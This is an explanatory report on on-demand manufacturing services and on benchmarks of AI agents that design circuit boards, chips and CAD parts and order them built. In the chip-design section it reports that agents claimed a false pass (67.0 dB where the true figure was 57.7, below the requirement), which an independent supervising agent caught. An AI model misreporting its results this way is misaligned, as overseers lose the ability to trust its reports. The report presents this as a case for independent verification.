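# On-demand manufacturing services and the limits of remote fabrication by AI agents

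## Custom manufacturing from an uploaded file

On-demand manufacturing means making custom parts, in any quantity, from a design file that the customer uploads. The customer picks a material and a finish on a web page, software calculates the price, and the parts arrive some days later. They may be circuit boards, machined blocks of metal, folded sheet metal or 3D prints. The component supplier MISUMI, in *What is on-demand manufacturing and how does it work?* (2022), distinguishes this from fast shipping of standard parts. An on-demand part exists only as a file until the customer orders it, so it can't be shipped from stock as a catalogue part can.

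The customer never has to visit the factory, talk to anyone there or own a tool. An AI agent, meaning a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, can also write design files and fill in order forms, on a website or through ordering tools built for agents. Such an agent may therefore already be able to get objects made on its own, or people may still control the result through the design work before the file, the checks on the order, and the assembly and testing after the parcel arrives. The answer depends on how the trade works, starting with why manufacturers take small orders from strangers.

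### How one part became worth making

A machine shop that makes one bracket does nearly all the office and setup work of making a thousand: somebody reads the drawing, estimates a price, emails it, programs the machine, sets it up and sends the invoice. In *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, Austin Vernon calls the cost of this work "soft costs" and estimates it at hundreds or thousands of dollars per small order in the United States. Vernon also estimates that steel accounts for only a few per cent of the cost of a low-volume steel part, and that shops making such parts may use their machines 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Vernon gives no source for these estimates and is an enthusiast for the companies trying to reduce soft costs, but customers also complained about the price of small orders. Jim Belosic, who founded the sheet-metal company SendCutSend in 2018, had wanted a custom dashboard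 for a car. Belosic told Miller, for *SendCutSend Makes Manufacturing Easy and Accessible for Everyone* (2024), that local shops wanted to make a thousand parts or charge a very high price for one.

Circuit board makers found an early way to make small orders affordable. A printed circuit board (PCB) is a layered board whose copper tracks connect electronic components, and factories make boards on panels much larger than a typical gadget needs. Preparing a panel costs about the same whether it carries one design or thirty. JLC Technology Group, a company founded in Shenzhen in 2006, put many customers' boards on the same panel, which spread the cost among them. Before that, engineers often struggled to find a factory that would accept a small order, according to JLCPCB's *JLC Technology Group Announces Public Listing* (2026), the group's own account of its history. The group now pools more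 than 20,000 board orders a day, according to its draft prospectus, 嘉立创's *首次公开发行股票并在主板上市招股说明书*. Its software sorts them by delivery date, board material, process and similarity of layout before fitting them together. An order with an unusual thickness or finish has fewer others to share a panel with, which is one reason standard options are cheaper.

3D-printing bureaus, which make parts to order for outside customers, took a different approach, using printers that need no mould and very little setup for each new shape. Shapeways and Ponoko let people upload a model, order the part with a click and receive it by post. By 2015 such services had spread to electronics. *One Click Manufacturing* (2017), by the circuit-design software company Altium, first appeared that year and described three services that priced a board and all its components without human intervention and in some cases delivered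 assembled boards in three days.

Machining and sheet metal are harder to price automatically because the cost depends on the part's shape, including how many times an operator must turn the block over, whether a cutter can reach a corner, and whether a bend will collide with the press. Instant-quoting software works these out from the customer's 3D model. According to Vernon, SendCutSend immediately gives the customer a yes or no, a price and a delivery date, then uses the same file to generate the machine's program, a place in the production queue and the shipping label. The software has removed the need for an estimator and much of the office work, but workers still load sheets into a laser cutter, lift out the parts, and bend, weld or coat them, often for only a few minutes per part.

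### Fabricators, brokers and contract manufacturers

The company that takes an order may not make the part. SendCutSend and JLC, which sells circuit boards worldwide as JLCPCB, are fabricators, meaning they own the machines. JLC makes most of its products at its five production bases in the Chinese provinces of Guangdong, Jiangxi and Jiangsu. The main exceptions are electronic components and stock mechanical parts. The draft prospectus of JLC (嘉立创) shows that in June 2025 its plants had 819 drilling machines for boards, 438 machines for placing components, 724 machines for mechanical parts and 856 3D printers.

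Xometry, an American company, is a broker. It quotes a price and takes payment, its staff check that the order can be manufactured, and it then matches the job to one of the independent workshops in its network. That network had nearly 5,000 active suppliers at the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *Xometry (XMTR) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Fictiv, which joined the MISUMI group in April 2025, does the same with partner factories in the United States, Mexico, India and China. The broker earns the difference between what the customer pays and what the workshop charges. In the third quarter of 2026 Xometry's gross margin on marketplace sales was 36 per cent, as Byerly reported in *What Xometry (XMTR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026), so about 64 cents of each dollar went on getting the parts made.

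Brokerage also limits what the machinist knows about a job. Xometry gives each job an internal number that identifies neither the customer nor the final project, and its partner shops work under non-disclosure agreements. This protects customers' trade secrets, but it also gives the machinist less information if a part looks odd, so the broker has to do more of the judging about what a part is for.

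A contract manufacturer builds complete products in volume for another company under a negotiated agreement. Instead of filling in a web form, the buyer emails requests for quotation and bargains by telephone over the price of each component. Altium thought in 2015 that online services would eventually use software to negotiate large component purchases. The boundary between online services and contract manufacturers has since blurred, with SendCutSend accepting orders of 10,000 pieces and more and Xometry pricing large or complicated jobs by hand on request. It remains because online fabricators are good at variety, but in long runs they compete with factories that do nothing else. JLC's gross margin on board orders above 20 square metres fell from 9.7 per cent in 2023 to 2.8 per cent in 2025, while its board business as a whole earned 28 per cent.

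### What the processes make, and from which files

To make a circuit board, a factory etches tracks into sheets of copper on glass-fibre laminate, presses the sheets together if there are more than two copper layers, then drills holes and plates them so that current can pass between layers. The customer supplies Gerber files, which describe each layer, and a drill file. Two or four layers are enough for most small devices, but 嘉立创 announced in September 2025 that it would make boards of 64 layers, more than 4.8 millimetres thick, with drilled holes as small as 0.1 millimetres. The company counts any order under one square metre as a sample, which allows for nearly 400 boards measuring five centimetres by five.

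Surface-mount assembly adds the components a bare board needs to work. One machine prints solder paste onto the board, another places the components on the paste, and an oven melts the solder. This requires two more files. The bill of materials (BOM) lists every component with its part number and quantity, and the pick-and-place file gives each one's position and rotation. JLC can solder up to 288 different kinds of component onto one board, with contacts as close as 0.35 millimetres. By comparison, a laptop's main board has about 190 kinds, with contacts as close as 0.4 millimetres, according to JLC's prospectus.

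The mechanical processes differ more from one another. The sizes below are rough, and every supplier publishes its own limits.

| Process | What happens | Usual materials | Usual largest size | Usual file | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC machining | A computer-controlled tool cuts the part from solid material | Aluminium, steel, brass, hard plastics | Half a metre to a metre | STEP | From 2 days at Fictiv |
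| Sheet metal | A laser cuts a flat outline and a press folds it | Aluminium, steel, stainless steel | A metre or more | DXF if flat, STEP if bent | A couple of days at SendCutSend |
| 3D printing | A machine builds the part up in thin layers | Plastics, resins, some metals | A few tens of centimetres | STL or STEP | 2 to 4 days for one JLC customer |
| Injection moulding | A press forces molten plastic into a steel mould | Plastics | Depends on the press | STEP | Traditionally months, because the mould comes first |

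A STEP file describes a solid object by its exact surfaces, a DXF file is a flat drawing, and an STL file approximates a shape with small triangles. None of these formats requires a file to state what the part is for.

Fictiv offers five kinds of 3D printing: FDM lays down a thread of melted plastic, SLA hardens liquid resin with light, PolyJet jets droplets of resin, and SLS and MJF fuse plastic powder. The choice affects a part's strength and surface finish more than its shape.

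Moulding is the exception in the table. Vernon estimates that a product made with moulds and dies has to sell hundreds of thousands of units to break even, which is why services that quote instantly mostly avoid them. This gives buyers flexibility but raises the unit price. MISUMI, which itself sells on-demand parts, advises that traditional manufacturing is often cheaper per piece for standardised goods in high volume.

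The suppliers and their satisfied customers reported these speeds, which describe simple orders under favorable conditions. The JLC customer was a team that built a two-legged robot in about 120 days using JLC's circuit boards, machined parts and 3D prints. The team's hardware engineer recalled revising a design in the evening and receiving the prototype two to four days later.

### The size of the business

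JLC listed its shares in Shenzhen on 4 August 2026, and on the first day the market valued it at more than RMB 100 billion (about 14 billion US dollars), according to TechNode's *PCB and EDA platform JLC debuts on Shenzhen exchange* (2026). The fullest recent figures are in *首次公开发行股票并在主板上市之上市保荐书* (2026), the letter in which the sponsoring bank, 国泰海通证券 (Guotai Haitong Securities), recommended the listing. In 2025 the group had revenue of RMB 10.23 billion (about 1.4 billion dollars), 28 per cent more than the year before. It handled over 21 million orders from 1.3 million paying users, or roughly 16 orders per user at about 70 dollars each. An order is normally for a few boards, from a buyer the factory doesn't know. In 2024 the five largest customers together brought in 1.37 per cent of revenue.

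Xometry takes fewer orders and targets companies. Its revenue was $687 million in 2025 and $252 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 40 per cent on a year earlier. That quarter, it also reported 93,812 active buyers and its first quarterly profit under standard US accounting rules. SendCutSend, which is private, sells more than $100 million worth of parts a year with about 350 employees, according to Vernon.

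These numbers are small compared with manufacturing as a whole. Xometry's chief executive, Sanjeev Singh Sahni, put the company's share of the custom manufacturing market at less than 1 per cent of 275 billion dollars, though a company seeking investors has reason to define its market broadly. The comparison is firmer for circuit boards. JLC's board sales in 2024 were about RMB 3.4 billion, roughly 1 per cent of the mainland Chinese board market that year. Most of the world's parts still come from factories that deal with established customers and expect large, repeated orders.

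### A sensor in five items

A small battery-powered sensor that logs the temperature in a storeroom illustrates the stages of a job. Besides an ordinary shop-bought battery, it consists of five items: a four-layer circuit board with its components, the base of an aluminium case, its lid, a cable joining the battery to the board, and firmware, the program that runs on the board's processor. JLCPCB or a similar service can make and assemble the board. SendCutSend, or JLC's own machining arm, can cut and bend the two halves of the case. A cable maker supplies the cable, and the firmware needs no factory.

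The upload page covers only the middle of the work. From idea to working unit, the job runs as follows:

1. Somebody decides what the sensor must measure, how long its battery must last and how large it may be.
2. A designer chooses components, draws the circuit, lays out the four copper layers, models the case, specifies the cable and writes the firmware.
3. The designer exports the files and runs a manufacturability check, which tests whether a given process can make the design.
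4. The buyer uploads the files, chooses options, compares prices, gives a delivery address and pays.
5. The buyer and the suppliers establish whether export-control law covers the files or the parts. The suppliers also check who is buying and whether the item is one that they refuse to make.
6. The factories make the board, solder on its components, cut and fold the case and crimp the cable.
7. Several parcels arrive, perhaps from different countries, and somebody fits the board, cable and battery into the case. The trade calls this final assembly a box build.
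8. Somebody powers the board for the first time, measures its voltages, loads the firmware and looks for faults. Engineers call this bring-up.
9. If there is a fault in the design, the designer corrects the files and orders a new version, known as a respin.
10. If the owner wants thousands of sensors, a contract manufacturer studies the design, negotiates a price and sets up a production line.

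## Producing a design that can be built

An upload page accepts only finished files, so somebody must first turn a request such as "log the temperature in a storeroom" into a circuit, a board and a case. For the board, the designer draws a schematic, a diagram of the connections between component pins, and chooses a real component for each symbol. Design software turns the schematic into a netlist, a list of the pins that must connect. The designer then arranges the components on the board (placement) and draws the copper tracks between them (routing). A design-rule check compares the copper with limits such as the minimum track width and the minimum gap between tracks. The software then exports the Gerber files, the bill of materials and the pick-and-place file.

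AI agents do some of these jobs better than others. They can now route most small and medium circuit boards without geometric errors. The evidence on schematics is older and much less encouraging. Agents are good at rebuilding a mechanical part from a dimensioned drawing but much less reliable when they start from a written description.

### Drawing the circuit and choosing the components

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) is the broadest test of schematic design. The researchers collected 300 board designs that engineers had shared on sites such as GitHub and OSHWLab, and rewrote each as a description of what the circuit must do. Six language models had to produce the circuits using a library of 2,914 datasheets (manufacturers' specifications for components). Each model split the circuit into modules such as power and communication, assigned components to each module, connected the pins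 inside it and then joined the modules together. Software checked the connections against a set of rules, and a circuit simulator tested whether voltages and currents stayed within safe limits.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did best. It passed 77.7 per cent of the connection checks and 67.9 per cent of the simulation checks, but only 8.15 per cent of its designs were entirely correct. Such a gap is expected when a single wrong wire can spoil a board. If an agent got each connection right 97.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, only about 8 per cent of its 100-connection boards would be free of errors.

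The models rarely went wrong on pins with familiar names, such as those for a clock signal or a USB line. They had more trouble with pins that can serve several purposes and with chips that need several separate ground connections. In a design for a soldering station, one model gave the same transistor terminal incompatible roles in two modules. The error disappeared when the prompt made the model write out each signal's path first. The storeroom sensor could have the same problem, because small processors usually let the designer choose whether a pin reads a voltage, sends data or switches something on.

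These scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came second, have both had several successors. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed rules can't anticipate every valid circuit design, so some of the designs that failed may have been workable.

Checking designs is a bigger problem than the age of the models. A programming agent can run tests after each change and find out at once whether the code works. A schematic has no equivalent tests, and usually nobody has a correct version to compare it with, as *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) points out. In that system, the model writes Python code that describes the circuit, and other software compiles it into a schematic for KiCad, an open-source program for designing circuit boards. *SchGen* (2026) also represents circuits as code, because raw schematic files contain so much formatting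 data that models often produce unusable ones. *pcbGPT* (2026) generates schematics from plain-language requirements for embedded and wearable devices, which would include the sensor.

People still have to review the results. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) found only one system that used a language model to validate a generated design against its specification, and concluded that this stage still needed human validation. It found no use of generative AI for security validation at this stage.

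The components must also be in stock, in packages that the factory's machines can place. Qiu and colleagues gave the models in their test the datasheets they needed, so the test didn't cover whether the models could choose parts that meet these requirements. An ordinary temperature logger is somewhat easier to design, because chip makers publish reference designs, which are complete example circuits that customers may adapt. An agent that starts from one has fewer connections to work out.

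### Placing the components and routing the tracks

Component placement affects both routing and how well the finished board works. A crowded arrangement may leave no room for tracks, and a temperature sensor beside a warm voltage regulator will read too high. But the main routing tests for agents start from boards with the components already placed, so they don't measure how well agents can place them.

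Routing is hard because each track limits where the others can go. A net is a group of pads, the metal contacts for component pins, that must connect to one another. Tracks from different nets can't touch, so a track often has to change layers through a via, a plated hole. A track laid early along the shortest path may block a later one.

*PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to KiCad's routing tools and assembled 679 real open-source boards for testing, with the original engineers' tracks as reference solutions. A board gets a "clean pass" only if every net is complete and KiCad's design-rule check finds no violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved a clean pass on 42 per cent of the small real boards in a single attempt, and on 65 per cent in the best of five attempts. It achieved none on ten medium boards, even with five attempts.

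GPT-5.4's success depended heavily on feedback from KiCad. It achieved the 65 per cent pass rate when it made one move at a time and read the state of the board after each. When it had to plan all its moves in advance, the rate fell to 19 per cent. When it wrote the tracks straight into the board file, only 2 per cent of boards passed. PCB-Bench, which another group presented in 2026, also covers placement and routing, but Song and colleagues note that it tests how well a model interprets a board, not whether the model can route one.

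Four months later, *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported far better results on boards from the same collection. The system divides the work between a planner and an executor. At first the planner uses only ordinary algorithms. For each net it finds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the separate pieces, so a net in five pieces gets four links. It then orders the nets by total length, shortest first. For each link it marks out a corridor, a rectangle around the two end points with a margin of 1.5 mm. If the end points are on different layers, the planner splits the link at its midpoint and reserves a small area there for a via.

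The executor draws the links one by one with KiCad's router, which can route a track around an obstacle or push other tracks aside. If a link fails, the executor tries other points in the corridor, searches a grid for a detour, goes back a stage or starts from another pad in the same piece of the net. If it still can't finish, it undoes the link and records where it got stuck and what was in the way.

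The planner calls a language model only at this point. The model receives pictures of the board, its coordinates and rules as text, the current plan and the failure reports. It returns a correction, such as a new corridor or a change of layer. Software checks that the correction is consistent, and the executor tries again while keeping the tracks that already work. This continues until every link is complete, the executor has no tasks left that it can attempt, or the system reaches its limit of 12 replans per board.

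Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 247 boards, 128 synthetic and 119 real. Small boards have up to 31 pads, medium boards up to 100 and large boards more than 100. The table gives the percentage of clean passes.

| Boards | Number | PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | The same system without a language model | Best other method | GPT-5.4 agent, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 128 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 (several routers) | 88 |
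| Small, real | 99 | 94.9 | 53.5 | 81 (a network trained by reinforcement learning) | 42 |
| Medium, real | 10 | 100 | 0 | 64 (Freerouting) | 0 |
| Large, real | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 (Freerouting) | Not tested |

Freerouting, a free router that uses no AI, remains a serious competitor. On the large boards, the difference between 40 and 30 per cent is a single board. The perfect score on medium boards also rests on only ten boards. It includes retries after the model failed to give a usable response, as well as an automatic clean-up of track angles. The large boards are difficult, since even the original engineers' layouts passed the same check on only nine of the ten.

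The design of the system mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, in both systems. With PCBWorld's step-by-step method, 34.3 per cent of its small boards passed and none of its medium ones did. In PCBRouteAgent, 92.9 per cent of the small boards and 80 per cent of the medium ones passed. The language model was still necessary. Without it, the conventional software completed 89 per cent of the connections on medium boards but finished none of the boards. The conventional software therefore does most of the routing, and the model resolves the last few conflicts that would otherwise leave the board unusable.

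This also makes routing cheap. With Haiku, PCBRouteAgent made 172 model calls for all 247 boards, at a total cost of $4.77, while the step-by-step agent made 22,529 calls and cost $20.72. A medium board took about two and a half minutes and cost three cents. The sensor, with a small processor and a few dozen other parts, would probably count as medium or slightly larger. However, the medium and large test boards all had two copper layers and the sensor has four, so these results are only a rough guide to the time and cost of routing it.

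### What a clean pass leaves unproved

A design-rule check tests a board's geometry. It can confirm that the copper matches the netlist and that no track is too thin or too close to another. If the schematic connects the battery to the wrong pin, a router will copy the mistake and the board will still pass.

A circuit board can also malfunction when every connection is right. One board in Zhang and colleagues' test had a USB port, which sends data as a difference in voltage between two wires, D+ and D−. Designers run the two tracks side by side so that interference affects both alike and the signals arrive together. The engineer who designed the original board did this, but PCBRouteAgent, which completed all 55 connections, sent D+ and D− along separate paths because its plan didn't represent them as a pair. A board routed this way might work at low speed and fail at high speed.

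The rules may be wrong for the factory. KiCad checks a board against the limits in its project settings, and each test board came with suitable ones. An agent that starts a new design has to set them. If it allows holes smaller than the factory will drill on a standard order, the board will pass in KiCad and the factory will reject it. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 systems, treats this as a general weakness of design agents. It argues that an agent's success at one stage doesn't establish that the next stage will accept its output. The receiving tool or engineer has to check the file and its versions, constraints and libraries.

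Engineers cover part of this gap with electrical simulation and expert review, but find other faults only after manufacture. Building the board and switching it on therefore provides the strongest evidence that a layout works.

### A working computer and a simulated chip

Quilter, a company that sells layout software, produced such a board in 2025. Its Project Speedrun was a Linux computer made of two circuit boards with 843 components, and it started up on the first attempt (Nijhawan, 2026). One board carried a four-core processor, 2 gigabytes of memory and 32 gigabytes of storage. The other provided Ethernet, USB, HDMI and audio. The layout was much harder than the storeroom sensor's, because fast memory and video signals tolerate few routing mistakes.

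Professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the layout, according to PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week*. Quilter's software did 98 per cent of the placement, routing and physics validation in 27 hours without human help. One engineer then spent 12 hours cleaning up the connector board and 26.5 hours on the processor board, a total of 38.5 hours, or about an eleventh of the quotation. The cleanup took longer than the software's run, so the last 2 per cent evidently included much of the difficult work. The first version worked, whereas projects of this kind commonly allow for three to five respins, so the project saved time beyond the layout hours.

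The AI's role in Speedrun was limited to layout, although Quilter's announcement, in I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World's First Computer Designed by AI* (2025), calls the machine the first computer designed by AI. The project started from a finished schematic, and the boards followed a reference platform from the chip maker NXP, according to VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer*. The software explores layouts by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error against a score, and isn't a general-purpose language model. Speedrun is good evidence that AI can do most of the placement and routing for a demanding board, but not that an agent could have devised the circuit.

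Language-model agents have gone further in the electrical design of chips. On-demand board and parts services don't make chips, but the work is informative because chip designers have software that checks electrical behaviour as well as geometry. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) set Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents to design an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage, such as a temperature sensor's output, into a number. "Tapeout" is the point at which a chip design goes to the factory. The agents wrote programs to generate the schematic and layout. They then ran the checking and simulation tools, read the results and revised the programs, and could repeat this loop hundreds of times.

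One agent received a cleaned-up version of an existing converter from an older project, without the original layout files. It met the specification in 18.9 hours with no human intervention. A second agent had no such reference but followed a set procedure, in which it modelled each block before drawing any circuits. It needed 26.8 hours, and its layout was 1.6 times as large. A third agent had only the specification. It missed the deadline despite four pieces of advice from a human designer and help from a stronger model, and its layout was 2.8 times as large as the first agent's. All three schematics had met the specification under typical conditions. The reference mainly helped with layout decisions, such as where to put the blocks and how much room to leave between them.

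In each case, the first realistic simulation of the finished layout gave a signal quality 8 to 13 decibels worse than predicted from the schematic, because neighbouring wires interfered with each other. The agent with the reference design found the cause by removing one kind of unwanted electrical effect at a time. It then moved the affected components, predicted a signal quality of 63.9 decibels and got 63.6. Agents can therefore diagnose subtle electrical faults when they have a simulator that reproduces them.

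The agents also reported false passes. In one case, the extraction tool misclassified some of the interference, so the agents reported 67.0 decibels when the correct figure was 57.7, below the required 60. A separate supervising agent, which recalculated the results from raw data, helped expose the error. Yoshioka concludes that verification has to be independent of the agent that made the design. The successful converters exist only in simulation, which left out noise and the small differences between supposedly identical components.

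Other models have reached a similar level. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on laying out chip circuits from finished netlists, and a layout that failed any required physical or functional check scored zero. GPT-6 Astra had the best average score on 21 public tasks, 80.26 out of 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the best on 19 private tasks, 67.01. As with boards, the agents started from a circuit that somebody else had designed.

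### Modelling mechanical parts

The sensor's case needs computer-aided design (CAD) files. A parametric CAD model records the dimensions and steps that produce a shape, so a designer can change the spacing of two screw holes and the software updates the rest of the part. Agents can write scripts for CAD programs, and software makers have begun to give agents direct access.

That access usually comes through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Anthropic released connectors for several design programs in late April 2026, according to *Anthropic links Claude to Adobe, Blender & Ableton* (Tarre, 2026). One of them, for Autodesk's CAD program Fusion, lets Claude create and change sketches and solid shapes in an open session and query their measurements (Anthropic, *Autodesk Fusion*, 2026). *Introducing the Fusion MCP* (Krenisky,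 2026), written for Autodesk, suggests that people who have never used CAD could describe an idea and get a digital starting point to refine into something manufacturable. The trade magazine DEVELOP3D expects the real benefit to come later, when AI can draw on the edits and failures behind existing models (*'Claude for CAD' arrives with Blender and Autodesk Fusion connectors*, 2026).

The Fusion connector runs on the user's computer and needs Fusion to be open there. Autodesk also has a remote server for administrative work such as managing projects and inviting collaborators. A newer service, described in Autodesk's *Fusion Compute MCP Server Public Beta*, lets an agent run Fusion in the cloud without a screen, so nobody needs to have the program open. An agent can instead use FreeCAD, a free program that it can control by writing Python.

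*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) compares 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks in FreeCAD. Each design gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely its shape matches a reference and one for how many of the specified dimensions are right. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An agent that got every dimension of a forked connector right but scored only 0.265 for shape received 0.419 overall. Ten wrong or missing dimensions reduce the overall score to zero, however many others are right.

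Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the best overall average at 61.03 per cent. It scored 84.66 per cent on the 40 tasks that supplied an engineering drawing, up from 62.64 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 5. The best average was 55.48 per cent on parts described in words and 44.37 per cent on tasks that required the agent to build a part and then produce a modified version. The tasks differed in more than the form of the instructions, so the drawings may not fully explain the higher score on the tasks that supplied them.

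The scores behind these averages varied widely from part to part. Nearly a third of all attempts scored zero, and every system failed the same five build-and-modify tasks. On a perforated plate with 86 specified dimensions, nine systems scored zero while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.999. An agent's past success is therefore limited evidence that its next part will be right, so someone or something has to measure each one. Trying again takes little money or time. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 tasks for about $318 and averaged 14 minutes per task.

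The benchmark doesn't test whether a workshop could make the parts. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) came closer to testing this, with 300 parts and eight models. It required walls at least 1 mm thick and holes at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their width, along with the dimensions and features in each part's brief. Of the 2,400 programs the models wrote, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58.1 per cent of those solids broke at least one requirement. The models were older, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had one attempt at each task, so current agents would probably do better. The manufacturing limits were also generic, whereas each supplier has its own.

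These models were much better at changing an existing part than at creating one. They succeeded on 59 to 72 per cent of edits to a supplied CAD file, but met all the requirements on only 5 to 30 per cent of the parts they had to create. The agents tested by Chen and colleagues scored low on editing because they had to build the original part as well. For the sensor, an agent would do better to adapt a proven case than to design a new one. It would still have to make the lid fit the base, and fitting parts together was a particular weakness. Given two parts, the best model identified the correct joint and its motion only 15.8 per cent of the time.

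*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with industrial parts, drawing on 19 categories of factory-automation equipment. Among the six largest models, between 56.5 and 81.2 per cent of the programs ran, depending on the model and the kind of input. Even programs that ran could produce the wrong part. The solids overlapped the correct shape by only 0.28 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical.

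Agents can also adapt a finished shape to a manufacturing process. A 3D printer that lays down melted plastic has trouble with steep overhangs, because there is nothing underneath to hold the plastic up. Conventional print software flags the overhangs but can't change the part. An agent can read the STEP file, find surfaces that overhang by more than 45 degrees, recommend turning the part over or adding a sloping edge, and save a corrected file. Researchers have demonstrated this on a model birdhouse, but one example doesn't show how often the method works.

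### Working out one fold in the sensor's case

The two halves of the sensor's case start as flat pieces of aluminium, called blanks. When a press folds a blank, the metal on the outside of the bend stretches and the metal on the inside compresses. A line somewhere between them keeps its length. The K-factor gives the depth of that line as a fraction of the sheet's thickness, measured from the inside face. The length of the line through the bend is the bend allowance:

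bend allowance = angle × (R + K·t)

Here the angle is in radians, R is the inside radius of the bend and t is the thickness of the sheet. Drawings usually give the length of each flange, or folded side, up to the outside corner. Adding two such lengths gives more metal than the part needs, so the designer subtracts a bend deduction. For a right angle it is:

bend deduction = 2(R + t) − bend allowance

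Suppose the sheet is 1.6 mm thick, the inside radius is also 1.6 mm and K is 0.40. A right angle is 1.571 radians, so the allowance is 1.571 × (1.6 + 0.64), or 3.52 mm. The deduction is 6.40 − 3.52, or 2.88 mm. A piece with outside flanges of 50 and 30 mm therefore needs a blank 77.12 mm long.

If the correct K is 0.40 but the agent assumes 0.50, it calculates a deduction of 2.63 mm and a blank of 77.37 mm. The blank is 0.25 mm too long, about twice the typical cutting tolerance of 0.127 mm. A base with two opposite walls has two such bends, so the error grows to half a millimetre, which may stop the lid from fitting. Chen and colleagues' benchmark allows a 1 per cent error in dimensions by default, so a similar check would accept the wrong blank length.

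The deduction also depends on the inside radius. If the supplier's tool leaves a radius of 2.4 mm instead of 1.6 mm, with K still at 0.40, the deduction rises to 3.22 mm and the original blank is 0.34 mm too long. K and the radius both depend on the tool and on how the press bends the sheet, so an agent needs the supplier's tooling data rather than handbook values for aluminium. Some suppliers publish this data in files that software can read. If the agent uploads the folded part as a STEP file, the supplier calculates the blank, but the agent still has to model a radius that the supplier's tools can make.

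## Getting a quote and placing the order

An agent with finished files can usually get a price within minutes, often without an account. Paying is harder because, depending on the service, the agent may need the customer's login, a person to open a payment page, or a business account that the manufacturer has approved. Even after payment, an engineer may pause the order and ask for new files.

### How software turns a shape into a price

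To order the sensor's aluminium case, for example, the agent uploads the folded base to SendCutSend as a STEP file, and the software detects its dimensions and works out the flat blank. The agent picks a material and thickness, such as 5052 aluminium 0.063 inches (1.6 mm) thick. It adds bending, threaded nuts for the lid's screws and perhaps an anodised finish, and sets the quantity. SendCutSend immediately shows a price per part, along with the prices at larger quantities.

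After the upload, the customer must confirm whether the drawing is in inches or millimetres. A wrong answer changes every dimension by a factor of 25.4. SendCutSend's size limits would expose some of these mistakes. The 77 mm blank calculated earlier would become 77 inches long, and the usual maximum is 44 inches. A bracket 20 mm square would become 20 inches square, which is within the limits, but it would need 645 times as much metal, so an agent with even a rough idea of the right price would notice the mistake.

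In July 2026 Xometry introduced new models for estimating the cost of machined parts. According to Xometry (2026), the models use the part's geometry, material and finish, and whether it is the only part in the job. They predict a range of possible costs for each job and how likely each cost is, so Xometry can judge how confident it is before it shows a quote. Xometry says accuracy improved by about 15 per cent in live tests, but its announcement doesn't give the baseline error.

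Xometry's software also recommends a manufacturing process, and buyers accept the recommendation more than 85 per cent of the time. To choose the process, the software predicts which industry the part is for, because an aerospace part, for example, probably needs tighter tolerances and a flight-grade alloy. The quoting engine therefore already makes a rough prediction about a part's purpose, although Xometry describes this only as a way to choose a process and material.

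The estimated cost is only one ingredient of the price. In early 2026 Xometry began wider use of a model that draws on the part's geometry, the options chosen and the customer's own history. The model produces a price-response function, which describes how the chance of a sale changes with the price. A seller that knows this function can look for the price with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = (price − cost) × probability that the customer accepts

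Suppose a part costs $100 to make, and the customer has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a price of $140, 40 per cent at $170 and 20 per cent at $200. The expected profits are $24, $28 and $20, so the seller should quote $170. If the seller estimates from another customer's past orders that the chance at $200 is 30 per cent, the expected profit at that price rises to $30 and the best quote is $200. Two customers could therefore receive different prices for the same file, so an agent that wants a fair price has good reason to ask several suppliers.

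For a circuit board, the software reads the size and number of layers from the Gerber files. Assembly adds charges that depend on the bill of materials. JLCPCB keeps about 700 common "basic" parts loaded on its placement machines, according to Verified Skill's *JLCPCB*, a set of third-party instructions for AI agents. It generally charges $3 for each different "extended" part that it has to load specially. A design with eight such parts would cost an extra $24 whether the customer ordered five boards or fifty. An agent can avoid some of these charges by choosing basic parts when it designs the circuit.

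### Why engineers still check paid orders

Software is good at finding design faults that break a numerical limit. SendCutSend publishes such limits for each material, including the smallest hole, the narrowest strip of metal between two cut-outs and the shortest flange its presses can bend. An agent can test a design against these limits before uploading it. Xometry gives feedback on manufacturability with the quote, and Xometry's *Instant Quoting Engine* describes prices that update whenever the customer changes a tolerance, thread or finish.

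But a part can meet every limit and still be wrong. For example, a lid can be easy to manufacture but half a millimetre too small for its base. Components on an assembled board can also end up at the wrong angle, because JLCPCB and KiCad measure the rotation of some components differently. JLCPCB shows a picture of every component in position before the customer orders, but somebody has to notice if one is the wrong way round. Verified Skill warns that JLCPCB's own review catches major errors but may miss a half-turn on symmetrical parts such as resistors and capacitors. A half-turn doesn't affect a resistor, but it can cause an electrolytic capacitor to fail.

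Engineers at some companies review the files again after the customer orders. Xometry does this between checkout and production. *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026), a trade-news post, reports that SendCutSend's staff do the same and contact the customer if they can't make a part. The evidence for SendCutSend is weaker because it comes from a news post, while Xometry describes its own process.

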